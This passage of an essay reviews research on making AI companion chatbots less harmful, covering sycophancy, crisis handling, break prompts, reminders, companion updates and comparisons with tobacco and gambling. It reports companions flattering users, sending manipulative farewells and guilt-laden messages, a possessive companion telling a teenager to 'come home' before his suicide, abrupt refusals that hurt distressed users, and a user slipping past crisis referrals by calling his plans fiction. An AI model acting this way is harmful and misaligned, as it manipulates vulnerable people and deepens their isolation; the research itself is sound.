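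A companion can also be candid without being unfriendly. Knox and colleagues distinguish sycophancy from constant amiability, in which the system stays warm even while it corrects the user. Suppose the widower says his sister invites him only out of pity. A sycophantic companion agrees that this must hurt. A candid one might say it can see why he would think so, then remind him that she asked him to cook with her last time. Knox and colleagues hypothesize that even constant amiability could make ordinary friction with people harder to tolerate.

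### When a user is in danger

The rarest failures may do the most damage. De Freitas cites audits in which companion apps often responded inappropriately to depression, anxiety and thoughts of self-harm. Knox and colleagues describe a Florida teenager who became more isolated as he grew closer to a possessive Character.AI companion, and who killed himself shortly after it sent a message asking him to "come home". A safe design would not produce that message, though the timing doesn't establish how much the chatbot contributed to his death.

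Average harm per use can hide this kind of danger. Suppose that 9,999 of every 10,000 conversations do one unit of harm each and the remaining one does 20,000. That conversation accounts for two-thirds of the total harm. Preventing it would reduce total harm more than halving the harm in all the others.

Referring users to a crisis line is the usual precaution, but it can fail when a companion misreads the situation. Knox and colleagues mention a user who got past such referrals by presenting his plans as fiction. This is a particular problem for companions because many offer role-play, so a safer one has to be able to drop the character when the danger may be real. It should also keep talking to users while directing them to human help, since an isolated person may experience a sudden refusal as another rejection.

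### A specification for a safer companion

In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026) propose a broader set of design rules based on 318 posts by Character.AI users who gave their age as 13 to 17. They call the rules CARE, for comprehensive needs, attachment-awareness, respectful empathy and ease of exit. Under CARE, designers should expect lonely people to use a product sold as entertainment, and should not assume that these people have a supportive family. The companion should be supportive without pretending to be human. It should also offer natural stopping points and let users save a conversation, because research on video games found that players were less frustrated when they could save before leaving.

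Knox and colleagues would go further and give some relationships a planned ending. They point to the Tamagotchi, a virtual pet that in some versions found a partner and moved away once its owner had raised it well. A companion could similarly leave to explore other activities or relationships. This might spare some users guilt, but an isolated user could easily take it as abandonment. It would also give the companion more pretended desires, when the aim was to have fewer. It seems better to let the user decide when to end the relationship, and to make ending it easy.

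Based on the teenagers' posts, Namvarpour and colleagues recommended letting users control what a companion remembers and take their data elsewhere. Protecting privacy is a stronger reason to do this than reducing dependence. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, giving the AI a memory had no effect on its appeal or on people's psychosocial health. But people in every group felt comfortable telling it personal things, so even a cold companion can collect a lot of sensitive information.

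Updates also need care, because an abrupt change in a companion's personality can cause grief. Knox and colleagues recommend that developers preserve the shared history when they upgrade a system and publish a plan, at launch, for what happens if the service closes.

Finally, a company needs to measure something other than time spent. Knox and colleagues suggest tracking signs of social withdrawal and any mention of large sacrifices made for the AI, while protecting users' privacy. Companies should also ask users to rate the AI again after a month, because Kirk and colleagues' results show that ratings from a first conversation exaggerate how much people will like a warm AI later. A user who comes back more often while enjoying it less may be in more trouble than one who just talks for hours.

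The evidence behind these proposals is uneven.

| Design rule | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|
| Keep relationship-seeking low | Four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues: weaker attachment, no loss of psychosocial health |
| Accept goodbyes | Experiments by De Freitas and colleagues: manipulation prolongs single sessions without adding enjoyment |
| Express no need for the user | Tested only at the moment of parting |
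| Disagree candidly | Three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues: a neutral AI left people slightly more satisfied with human contact than a sycophantic one |
| Let users control memory | Memory itself had little effect; user control is untested |
| Keep updates stable | Proposed by Knox and colleagues without a trial |
| Respond well to crises | Audits have found failures; the proposals come without a trial |
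| Measure more than time spent | Proposed by Knox and colleagues without a trial |

None of these experiments tested the whole specification, and none recruited isolated people. The rules could also interact. For instance, users might accept disagreement from a warm companion but stop using a reserved one that disagrees.

### Can warmth comfort people without binding them?

Critics can accept all of this and still doubt that it addresses the main problem. If a companion comforts people because it seems to care about them, that same appearance of care may make it hard to give up. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that features that make companions effective can also cause harm.

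Several results support the objection. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, appeal and attachment peaked at the same dose. Sycophancy on a standard test also rose as the model was steered to be friendlier, from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. Talking about personal matters instead of politics increased people's reliance on the AI by 8.6 points, about three times as much as relationship-seeking behaviour did. A designer can't remove personal conversation from a companion, because that is what people use it for.

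Ibrahim and colleagues' explanation is that people became less satisfied with their friends because the AI made them feel almost as well understood. If that is right, an honest companion that listened very well might have the same effect too.

Removing romance may not be enough to make a companion safe either. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 8,207 interactions that people had described on Reddit and sorted the companions into ten roles. Romantic partners were often linked to strong attachment, but coaches and guardians were more often linked to disruption of daily life and offline relationships. People who post about their companions are not typical users, and the study can't show that the role caused the disruption.

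Researchers have already separated some of the harm of AI companions from their warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues gave all their versions the same instructions about tone and varied only how they responded to people's views, so the affirmation lowered satisfaction rather than the tone. Manipulative farewells kept people talking without adding to their enjoyment. Friendliness and flattery tend to occur together, as they did in Kirk and colleagues' model, but developers can still train a friendly model to disagree.

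The reply is weaker for attachment itself. The steering vector changed many things at once, including humour, claimed emotions, stories about the AI's own life and signs of investment in the user, so the trial can't show which of these comforted people and which made them sad to leave. People may be comforted mostly by attentive listening and become attached mostly because of the claimed feelings, but nobody has tested this.

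An experiment could test whether a companion is safer when it doesn't claim to have feelings. Researchers could give lonely and isolated people one of two companions for several months. Both would listen closely and remember what the person said, but only one would claim to have feelings and to miss them. The researchers would measure loneliness between conversations, and distress when access ended. If both companions relieved loneliness equally but the one that claimed feelings caused more distress, designers could remove those claims without reducing the relief. If people became just as attached to the companion that made no such claims, designers would have to decide how much dependence is acceptable in exchange for the relief.

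## Does steering users toward other people work, and what can it cost?

A designer who thinks the widower depends too much on his AI companion can try to reduce his use of it or help him spend more time with other people. The methods range from showing a line of text to closing the service. Researchers have barely tested the gentler methods, and most of what they know about the harsher ones comes from cases where companies changed a companion for other reasons.

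### Reminders that the companion is not human

The mildest method is to remind users at intervals that they are talking to software. New York and California have passed laws requiring such reminders. The idea is that people will feel less close to a chatbot if they remember that it can't feel anything for them.

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, dispute this in a February 2026 opinion paper. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they point out that people in relationships with chatbots already know they aren't talking to a human and become attached anyway. Some people may confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't tease them or turn their whole school against them. Confiding makes people feel closer, so a reminder that it isn't human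 could strengthen the attachment that lawmakers hoped to weaken.

Reminders might also hurt people. Laestadius warns that telling an isolated person that their one source of support isn't human "may backfire by making them feel even more alone". One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of harm in AI companionship, had no one else to vent to and felt "really sad that I'm venting to an AI". No reminder prompted that remark, so it shows only that some users already feel this way. Campos-Castillo also raises a more extreme danger, that a user told that the companion doesn't exist in this reality might want to die to join it. A young person who died by suicide had expressed such a wish in a final message.

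These arguments are untested, and so is the belief that reminders prevent attachment, because no published experiment seems to have compared companion users who see reminders with users who don't. Michigan State University (2026) reports that the two researchers want studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to phrase them. They expect a reminder to do less harm in a light conversation than in one about loneliness. If they are right, a reminder at the start of the widower's session would be safer than one just after he mentions his wife.

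### Break prompts

A break prompt interrupts a long session and suggests that the user stop for a while. ChatGPT shows one during unusually long conversations, partly to reduce unhealthy emotional attachment, according to Madhyamam Online's *OpenAI adds “take-a-break” prompts to ChatGPT, aims to curb emotional over-reliance*. Such messages have a longer history in gambling, but no published trial seems to have tested whether they shorten chatbot sessions or whether users spend the time saved with other people.

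The makers of Niagara Launcher, a phone app, surveyed people who had turned on a feature that interrupts unwanted app use. In *Usage Breaker Results*, users' median perceived change in unwanted use was zero, though about three-quarters gave the feature at least 3 out of 6 for making them more aware of their habits. These users had chosen to be interrupted, and a lonely person who never asked for a prompt may pay it less attention.

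People who get company from an AI may resent being prompted to stop using it. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (2026), a study of people with cognitive impairments who use AI, describes a person whose doctor recommended a chat interface that discouraged continuous use. Caregivers and professionals valued such limits because they feared that AI would weaken already fragile relationships. Users did not always welcome the interruptions, particularly when the AI was easier to reach than other people. "Sometimes I keep talking to it, and I don't want to stop," one participant said, explaining that it felt like having someone there. A prompt to take a break does not give such a person anyone else to talk to.

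### Suggesting a friend or a professional

Shi and colleagues found that a month of personal conversations with AI shifted people's preferences towards confiding in it. They propose that the AI occasionally encourage users to share the same concern with a friend, a relative or a mental health professional. This addresses the problem more directly than a break does, because it might keep users in the habit of telling people things. But there appears to be no published trial that measures whether people phone, message or meet anyone after a chatbot suggests it.

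The closest experiment tested warnings about a chatbot's limits. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots*, asked 768 college students to imagine that their university had introduced a chatbot for questions about stress, sleep and similar problems. The researchers randomly assigned each student to read one of four descriptions of the chatbot. Some included a promise to protect users' data, and some included a warning that the chatbot could not replace diagnosis, therapy or crisis care and that users in severe distress should contact a professional or the emergency services. Students then rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

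| What the description included | Risk of relying on the chatbot too much | Intention to seek professional help |
|---|---|---|
| Neither message | 3.10 | 3.34 |
| Privacy promise only | 3.03 | 3.39 |
| Warning only | 2.66 | 3.77 |
| Both messages | 2.42 | 3.96 |

On average, the warning raised students' intention to seek help by half a point, or about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Students who read it were also more willing to use the chatbot as a supplementary source of support, so a company could add such a warning without expecting to lose users.

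The experiment measured intentions, as the researchers stress, and no one in it talked to a chatbot. Students read a warning to contact a professional if their distress became severe and then reported whether they would, so some may simply have agreed with what they had just read. They also had no bond with the imaginary chatbot, whereas the widower has talked to his companion every night for months and might scroll past the same message. And a student's willingness to see a counsellor is weak evidence of whether the widower would ring his sister.

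The trial of Flourish, the coaching app that encourages contact with other people, offers some indirect evidence that steering users toward others works. But the trial tested the whole app, so we can't tell how much that encouragement contributed to the results, if at all.

### When the AI refuses to continue

A refusal in the middle of an emotional conversation can do harm, which Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, call "abrupt refusal secondary harm". Someone confides in a warm, attentive chatbot, a safety system detects signs of a crisis, and the next reply is a scripted line such as "I can't continue this conversation". Ni and Yang describe a user of the social platform RedNote who had felt unconditional empathy from a chatbot until an automated warning interrupted, leaving the user distressed and helpless. They compare this to a therapist ending treatment without a transition.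 A user refused this way may feel rejected or ashamed, and may stop seeking help from people as well as from AI.

Ni and Yang support this hypothesis with users' reports and the comparison with therapy, but they have no data on what happens to people after a refusal. Even a rare reaction could affect many people, however. Ni and Yang cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 700 million weekly users in July 2025, that was about a million people a week.

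Ni and Yang would replace the sudden refusal with a staged one. The AI explains early on that it has safety rules. If a conversation becomes dangerous, it acknowledges the user's distress, says in plain language which topics it has to limit, and makes clear that the user has done nothing wrong. It then offers two to four choices, such as doing a calming exercise, drafting a message to someone the user trusts, or planning a call to a helpline.

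This seems better than a scripted exit, and it would be easy to try. But some of the sample wording conflicts with other advice on safe design. In one line, the chatbot mentions what is "safe for both of us", as though it were also at risk, and in another it looks forward to the user's next visit. A designer who wants the user to rely more on people should rewrite both.

### When a companion changes or disappears

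The best evidence on withdrawal comes from an unintended effect of regulation. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic roleplay for users everywhere. Companions that had returned users' advances now replied, "let's change the subject."

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) examined 12,793 posts from Reddit forums about Replika in January and February 2023, before and after the app removed erotic roleplay. The number of posts rose from 93 to 374 a day after the removal. Positive and negative posts had been about equally common, but negative ones now outnumbered positive ones by more than two to one. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65%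 of posts. Negativity did not rise similarly in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update, so the removal is the most likely cause.

The researchers also read 100 posts that their software had classified as sad. Sixty linked the sadness to changes in the companion, and 40 described losing it altogether. Forum moderators were worried enough to post links to suicide prevention hotlines. In March the company let people who had joined before February go back to the old version.

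The posts show that some users suffered, but not how many. Users who didn't mind the change had little reason to write about it, and even after the change, fewer than one post in 150 mentioned mental health problems. The change was also unusual, because companions that had seemed to want their users now turned them down, and subscribers lost a feature they were paying for. A companion that became a little more reserved might cause less distress.

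*Mourning the loss of AI companions* (2026), published in Nature Human Behaviour by the same researchers, compares the Replika update with OpenAI's update of ChatGPT from GPT-4 to GPT-5. According to De Freitas's summary, both updates provoked a backlash, but Replika users expressed more sadness, used more language that suggested poor mental health, and more often described a total loss of the companion's personality. With both products, signs of poor mental health and longing for the old version were more common among people who wrote about the chatbot as someone they were attached to. A company that makes a general-purpose assistant less companionable may therefore badly hurt a minority of users even if the average reaction is mild.

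Experiments suggest that users mourn a changed companion less if they can restore the old version. De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update and rate how much they would mourn the original companion, on a 100-point scale. The average was 8 if the companion stayed the same, 51 if it turned cold and rejected them, and 39 if it turned cold but the company let them restore the old version. But offering that option when nothing had changed raised the average from 8 to 16, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden change.

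Users can mourn their old companion even when an update improves it. In a similar experiment, people imagined that their companion had become more capable but could also be in love with more than 600 other users at once. They agreed that the new version was technically better, but mourned the old one far more than people whose companion hadn't changed (40 compared with 14). Users could react the same way to an update that made a companion steer them towards other people, if it also made the companion seem less devoted. These ratings describe imagined losses, and people often predict their own feelings badly, but the ratings fit what Replika users wrote after a real loss.

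Companies could prepare users for the loss of a companion. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026) reports that no platform has built a deliberate ending into its product, and proposes that companions help users develop skills for human relationships that outlast the companion. Nobody has tested whether this reduces grief. A simpler precaution is to introduce a more reserved companion only to new users, who have no earlier version to miss. Someone in the widower's position would lose a companion he talks to every night if his were changed.

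### People who want to stop

Some users try to quit without any pressure from a designer. 404 Media's *Inside ‘AI Addiction’ Support Groups* describes Nathan, a teenager who stayed up late talking to Character.AI bots. At a sleepover with friends, he wished he could leave the room to talk to the bots, and he deleted the app the next morning. He later reinstalled it and used it for a few months before deleting it again. David, a 40-year-old web developer, cancelled plans with his wife to stay in his office with chatbots. He can go a week or two without them, "and then it's like a light switch gets flipped."

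Such relapses are common in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which analyses posts and comments by Reddit users who felt addicted. Of 28 people who had tried to cut down or stop, often by deleting the app or their account, 13 found it helpful and 15 did not. For people who used chatbots for escapist role-play, switching to other activities, such as writing, gaming or a hobby, helped in 18 of 19 cases.

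Making real connections helped all four of the people who were attached to a chatbot as a companion, and none of the three who used it for role-play. Seven cases are too few to establish a difference, though it makes sense that human company would help people who miss it. One of the four deleted the app for good, contacted old friends and made new ones. An isolated user may have no old friends to contact. People who quit successfully may also be more likely to write about it.

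Products can also make quitting harder. Shen and colleagues quote a Character.AI message warning users who were deleting their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared". One former user told a support forum about constant emails containing messages from characters. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* described companions that contacted them unprompted or kept asking for reassurance that the user loved them. A company can remove all of this without restricting anyone who wants to stay.

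In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, giving up AI for two weeks led people to socialise more, but they were paid to give it up and had mostly used it as a tool rather than a companion. Nathan and David had to manage alone. Several people told 404 Media they had turned to online groups because therapists didn't take the problem seriously or because they knew of nowhere else to go. A companion that tells users to see a professional may be sending them to someone unfamiliar with their problem.

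### How well do human programmes reduce loneliness?

Steering can only help if there is something better to steer people towards. The largest review of programmes against loneliness, *Are loneliness interventions effective for reducing loneliness?* (2025), combined 280 studies and found a small to moderate benefit in the first four weeks after a programme ended. Danvers, in *The Best Interventions for Reducing Loneliness*, puts the benefit at half a standard deviation. Two smaller reviews are broadly consistent.

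| Review | Evidence it combined | Fall in loneliness soon afterwards | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Are loneliness interventions effective for reducing loneliness?* | 280 studies of many kinds | 0.50 standard deviations | Lasted up to six months |
| *Loneliness as a Public Health Challenge* | 16 randomised trials | 0.65 (0.05 to 1.26) | No significant effect |
| *What works to reduce loneliness* | 22 psychological programmes, before and after | 0.79 (0.38 to 1.19) | Not part of this comparison |

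The last figure is probably too high, because it compares people's scores before and after a programme, and lonely people often improve somewhat without one. The disagreement about lasting effects matters more. The six-month figure comes from MedBound Times' *Loneliness Interventions Help but Are Not a Cure-All*, which describes the largest review. That review included 72 studies of long-term effects. *Loneliness as a Public Health Challenge* covered only 16 trials in total, so it had much less chance of detecting a lasting benefit.

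These effects are larger than those in the trials of AI companions. The comparison is rough because the studies involved different groups of people and compared the interventions with different alternatives. Still, a designer has some reason to think the widower could benefit more from a good programme than from his companion, if he can get into one and is willing to attend.

In *Loneliness as a Public Health Challenge*, cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people question and change unhelpful patterns of thought, had the largest effect of any approach (0.73). The trials also tended to find larger benefits when participants started out lonelier. A lonely person may assume that others will reject him, and therapy can help him test that assumption. Danvers concludes that loneliness comes mainly from people's attitudes, and that the best response isn't just to "get out there". That goes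 too far, because a treatment can work without addressing the original cause. But the therapy results are still a problem for simple steering, because telling the widower to go to his sister's doesn't change his expectation that he'll be a burden at her table.

Therapy also can't supply company to someone who has none. In befriending, volunteers or other visitors keep lonely people company in person or by phone, but the results are uneven. *Nurse-led pathways for loneliness and social isolation in older adults* (Sun and Estiva, 2026) describes a trial of 119 people in which regular calls from nursing students reduced loneliness and isolation. In another trial of about the same size, six home visits and five calls to each person from nursing students and volunteers had no clear overall effect.

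Some small trials have found that group programmes reduce loneliness. One, with 69 older women, reported a large fall in loneliness, but the researchers did not follow the women after the programme ended. Another, with only 27 participants, found that group sessions about the meaning of loneliness helped. MedBound Times reports that digital-only programmes tended to work less well than those in person.

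In social prescribing, a health worker refers a patient to a community activity such as a choir or a walking group. Sun and Estiva warn against treating the referral as a success, because the patient may never go. Poor hearing, a fear of falling, the cost of transport or a venue with stairs can keep a patient away, as can grief or the memory of being left out of a group before. The local service may also lack money or staff, or the area may have no suitable group.

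### From a suggestion to a first meeting

The trials mostly show how well a programme works for people who enrol. A companion makes its suggestion to everyone, including those who will never follow it. If the people who ignore it are unaffected, the average benefit is

average benefit = share who take part × benefit to those who take part

Suppose a local group reduces loneliness by 0.5 standard deviations among people who attend. If one in five users follows the companion's suggestion and attends, the average benefit across all users is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 standard deviations. If practical help doubles attendance, that average doubles, even though the group is no better. This is why Sun and Estiva want services to report how many people complete a first contact, not just how many they refer.

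In the proposed method for nurses, the nurse first finds out why a person lacks company and agrees with them on a goal in the person's own words. Together they choose the smallest practical step, deal with obstacles such as hearing or transport, and make sure that a named contact is expecting the person. Afterwards the nurse checks what happened. If the meeting failed, the nurse changes the plan and does not take the failure as proof that the person lacks motivation.

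A companion could do some of the same work. If it only tells the widower that he should see his sister more, he has to work out how by himself. A more useful companion would ask what makes the dinners hard, and might learn that he can't face the table where his wife used to sit. It could then suggest meeting his sister at a café, help him write the message, and ask the next evening whether she had replied. If he wanted to try a bereavement group, it could find one nearby, check the bus times and help him write to the organiser to ask whether he could come late and leave early.

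The main experimental support for this comes from the study of people who rehearsed a difficult conversation with an AI, but those participants already had someone to talk to. Sun and Estiva's method is an untested proposal, and it depends on a nurse who can visit, phone ahead and change the plan. A companion might also recommend a group that stopped meeting a year ago, which could put the widower off trying another.

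Sun and Estiva argue that routinely screening patients for loneliness is justified only if services can help the lonely patients they identify and local organisations have room for those who are referred. A company that programs its companion to send isolated users to local groups should meet the same conditions. Where there are no groups and the user has no relatives, a weekly call from a trained volunteer may be the most realistic alternative, but somebody has to recruit the volunteers and pay for their training.

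## Does the comparison with drugs, tobacco and gambling hold?

Supporters of harm reduction for AI companions rely on a comparison with drugs. They argue that needle exchanges and methadone helped people who weren't going to stop, so safer companions should help people like the widower. That follows only if companions resemble drugs in the ways that made those programmes work. Companion users behave much like drug users, but company is a different kind of thing from heroin or nicotine, and the businesses that would have to make companions safer also make money from them.

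### How companion users resemble drug users

People often keep using a companion after they have seen the risks. Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026), in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, interviewed 20 long-term users, some of whom described their dependence clearly and carried on. One said of relying emotionally on ChatGPT, "I am not blind." Eom and colleagues argue that warnings about heavy use are based on the assumption that people will stop once informed. But they recruited on forums for companion users, where they were unlikely to meet people who had quit because of a warning.

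People hide their use of AI companions out of shame, as they do with drugs. One participant posted a screenshot of a conversation with a companion and deleted it within two hours, after strangers responded with insults such as "you are psychotic". A teenager whose post Namvarpour and colleagues analysed thought it would be "way too humiliating" to show such chats to future friends. Someone who hides a companion can't ask a friend whether it is helping. Discouragement can add to the shame. One of Eom and colleagues' participants felt "stigmatized just for having a feeling" when ChatGPT's safety system changed its tone and displayed a badge.

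Excluding people may also push them towards worse products. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chat in late 2025. Teenagers then asked for alternatives on Reddit, and small developers went there to recruit them, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026). Dennis Colley, who runs the site HereHaven, said of the people leaving Character.AI, "I'm totally trying to capitalise on it." Many of the platforms the Bureau reviewed only required users to tick a box to confirm their age. Seewa AI, one of the platforms reviewed, told users that it encrypted their conversations, but its developer could read all of them.

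These accounts show that some users moved, but not how many. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about romance with AI, describes people who left a platform over its filters but didn't give up intimate AI. But some teenagers in Namvarpour and colleagues' study, including one who had spent more than ten hours a day on Character.AI, stopped using it because the restrictions had made it dull. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) suggests that strict limits on sexual content may send users to less regulated sites. That is plausible, but nobody has measured how many would switch and how many would lose interest.

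### Where the comparison fails

A lonely person needs company before ever talking to an AI and may still need it after stopping, whereas someone who has never tried heroin or nicotine has no need for either. Namvarpour and colleagues found that teenagers commonly drifted away from Character.AI once they began to have new social interactions. Nicotine addiction doesn't usually end because someone makes a new friend. In a later study by Namvarpour and colleagues, some young users experienced age restrictions as the loss of a way to cope, and wanted time to adjust and an alternative.

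Moderate use may also be harmless. Every cigarette does some damage, but in the trials described earlier, ten or fifteen minutes a day with a companion did not leave people lonelier than the comparison activities did. In this respect, gambling is a closer match than smoking. Most gamblers play for recreation, though a minority can become addicted without taking any drug. *The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions* (Bjørseth, Simensen and colleagues, 2021) gives estimates of problem gambling in Europe that range from 0.1% to 3.4% of the population.

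Another difference is what a person gains by stopping. A smoker who quits is better off even if nothing replaces the cigarettes, but the widower gains from deleting his companion only if something better takes its place. A stop-smoking service can therefore reasonably count the people who quit. A companion company would learn almost nothing about whether its former users were better off by counting deleted accounts, and would have to find out who they now spent time with.

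Finally, a company can change a companion that people are already using, whereas a tobacco company can't change the cigarettes it has sold. A software update can remove manipulative farewells from every conversation overnight, but updates can also harm users. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 cases, from 19 platforms, in which a company altered or withdrew a companion. Immediately afterwards, posts in the related Reddit communities expressed more anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal feeling. Several of these effects were larger when the company had removed or restricted the features through which users kept up the relationship.

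Those averages probably exaggerate the effect of an ordinary update, because Do and colleagues included only outright closures, losses of access, and other changes that had already provoked complaints. But the finding limits how far designers can copy drug policy, because changing a companion can make users mourn the old version, a problem health services don't face when they improve their needles.

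### The seller profits from use

Unlike a needle exchange, which earns nothing when people inject more, companion companies usually earn money by keeping their users. Minh Luong, who built and later sold a platform called OpenCharacter, told the Bureau that the push in the business was to "just maximise engagement". Seewa AI emails users who have been silent for several days with messages such as "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?"

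AI companion companies don't always have an incentive to increase hours of use. Seewa AI charges $12.49 or $24.99 a month and allows ten free messages a day, so its limit on use is a way to sell subscriptions. Subscribers pay the same flat fee however long they talk. Eom and colleagues argue that these companies sell continuity, since users have to keep paying to keep the relationship. Such a company could shorten the widower's sessions without losing revenue, but it would lose his fee if he made enough friends to cancel.

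Tobacco companies are an example of sellers adopting the language of harm reduction. Sircar, Fleming and Bialous (2022), in *Does a human rights-based approach to harm reduction support commercialized harm reduction?*, trace the companies' campaign to a 2001 report by the US Institute of Medicine, which accepted reducing the harm of continued smoking as a proper aim for public health. Sircar and colleagues found 241 documents and web pages about harm reduction, published between 2017 and mid-2022, on the sites of five large tobacco companies. The companies presented the choice between cigarettes and newer products as a matter of consumer preference, and wrote little about giving up nicotine altogether.

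*Tobacco industry messaging around harm* found that two of those companies, Philip Morris International and British American Tobacco (BAT), made only limited and inconsistent use of the phrase "harm reduction" in press releases and annual reports from 2011 to 2021. This is compatible with Sircar and colleagues' finding, because they also searched for variants such as "less harmful" and looked at whole websites. BAT still uses the idea commercially. On its page *Reducing harm*, it says the science of harm reduction has a role in "building consumer trust" in its products.

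Sales figures are a better test than language. In 2020 Philip Morris International, which makes Marlboro, set what it called an "aspirational" target of selling fewer than 550 billion cigarettes in 2025, down from 707 billion in 2019. In *Analysis of Philip Morris International's 'aspirational' target for its 2025 cigarette shipments*, Mehegan, Gallagher and colleagues (2024) calculated that the company would have reached the target if its sales had kept falling as they had since 2012. Instead the decline almost stopped. Philip Morris International (2026) reported shipping 607.4 billion cigarettes in 2025, about 10% more than the target. Its revenue from cigarettes and other products that burn tobacco rose by 2.5% that year, mainly because it charged more.

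Smoke-free products now brought in 41.5% of the company's revenue, and some of their buyers may be former smokers who are better off. But the company kept selling the dangerous product alongside the safer one. In New Zealand, according to *Looking back and planning ahead*, BAT and another large company strongly opposed laws intended to nearly end smoking there, while Philip Morris used a loophole to introduce a cheap new smoked product.

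A safer product can still be useful, and e-cigarettes would show the same benefit in trials whatever their manufacturers' motives were. But the comparison with tobacco suggests how to judge a companion company that claims to practise harm reduction. One good sign would be that it withdraws its manipulative characters instead of selling a gentler one beside them. Another would be that it sets a target it couldn't reach by doing nothing. Many people lose interest in a companion after a few weeks, so a company that promises the average new user will talk less by the third month might not have to change anything.

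A seller can also exaggerate how inevitable use is. *Availability, appeal, and addictiveness by design* argues that nicotine companies stress personal choice and present use as inevitable, while playing down how their own design and marketing create addiction. In 1984, Amsterdam's health service could truthfully say that people would inject with or without its needles. But if a company emails "I miss you" to a man who has stopped writing, it can't truthfully say that he would have come back without the email.

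### What limits and pop-ups do for gamblers

Gambling companies face a similar conflict of interest, and researchers have studied the tools they offer to help people gamble less. Riley, Oakes and Lawn (2024), in *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, reviewed 55 studies and found that few people use the voluntary tools. In an analysis of almost 50,000 gamblers, 1.31% set a spending limit. Heavy gamblers who set a limit cut their spending more than those who did not, but people who set one have probably already decided to gamble less.

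Prompts lead more gamblers to set limits, but the absolute increase is small. When researchers messaged users of Australian betting sites, 0.71% set a deposit limit, compared with 0.08% of users who received no message. Riley and colleagues describe another study in which prompts led more people to set limits but did not reduce gambling.

Pop-up messages that interrupt play look more promising. Bjørseth and colleagues combined 18 studies and found a medium effect on behaviour, such as the amount bet (g = 0.51, 95% CI 0.26 to 0.75), and a slightly smaller one on thinking. The results varied widely between studies and mostly concern the short term, and some of the studies did not assign people at random. The messages could also give gamblers information they might not have, such as how much they had spent or that the last spin doesn't affect the next. A reminder that he has been talking for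 an hour gives the widower less new information that might change his mind.

Information alone seems to do little. In *Educational interventions for erroneous gambling beliefs among Norwegian online casino players*, a video and a quiz about common mistakes had no detectable effect on how people gambled. Compulsory versions shown before a game were associated with lower expected losses than voluntary ones, which is consistent with how few people use other optional tools.

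Personal contact may do slightly more. A state-owned Swedish operator telephoned customers whose gambling looked risky. Over the next four weeks, 53% of them cut their expected losses by more than half, as did 47% of a comparison group, according to *Motivational telephone intervention to risk gamblers by a state-owned gambling operator*. The calls were therefore much less effective than the 53% figure alone suggests. The customers who received calls had also been losing more beforehand, so they had more room to cut back.

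Exclusion has a larger effect on the people it covers, but some still gamble elsewhere. Riley and colleagues describe a study in which many gamblers excluded from casinos kept gambling in neighbouring jurisdictions. In another study they describe, staff intervened appropriately in only 7% of cases where a player showed signs of a problem, and the researchers suggested that the venues' economic interests might explain this.

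Governments can make a limit harder to get around by applying it to the whole market. *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers* contrasts Germany, where a monthly deposit limit of €1,000 for online sports betting applies across all licensed operators, with Belgium, where a weekly limit of €200 applied to each website separately. A time limit on one companion app would work like the Belgian rule, because a user who reached it could open a second app. A limit across all apps would require them to share records of who was talking to a companion and for how long, which many users would dislike more than the limit.

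Based on the gambling studies, designers can therefore expect optional limits to reach few people, though prompts may shorten some sessions. Even a limit that works would have a different effect, because stopping early saves a gambler money but may just leave a lonely person alone sooner.

### When discouragement increases total harm

The formula for total harm shows how much leakage a restriction can tolerate. The numbers here are invented. Suppose people spend 100 hours a day on a companion and each hour does one unit of harm, for a total of 100. The company then restricts the product. As a result, 20 of those hours stop, 60 continue as before, and 20 move to a product three times as harmful. The new total is

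60 × 1 + 20 × 3 = 120

Total harm has risen by 20%, although total use has fallen by 20%. More generally, if a share s of use stops and a share m moves to a product k times as harmful, total harm changes by

m(k − 1) − s

| Use that stops | Use that moves | Harm per hour of the new product | Change in total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 3 times as high | −10% |
| 20% | 10% | 3 times as high | None |
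| 20% | 20% | 3 times as high | +20% |
| 20% | 20% | 1.5 times as high | −10% |

So a restriction can backfire even if more people quit than move, if the alternative is harmful enough. When equal amounts of use stop and move, the restriction breaks even if the alternative is twice as harmful. Nobody has measured m or k for companions. The Bureau's report makes a high k believable for some sites, but users could also move to a general-purpose assistant with better safeguards. In that case k might be below 1, and moving would reduce harm.

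Making a product safer can also drive people away. Suppose the company instead cuts the harm of each hour by 40%, and 10 of the 100 hours move to the worse product because users find the safer companion dull. Total harm then falls from 100 to 90 × 0.6 + 10 × 3 = 84, a reduction of 16% rather than the 40% it would have been if no hours had moved.

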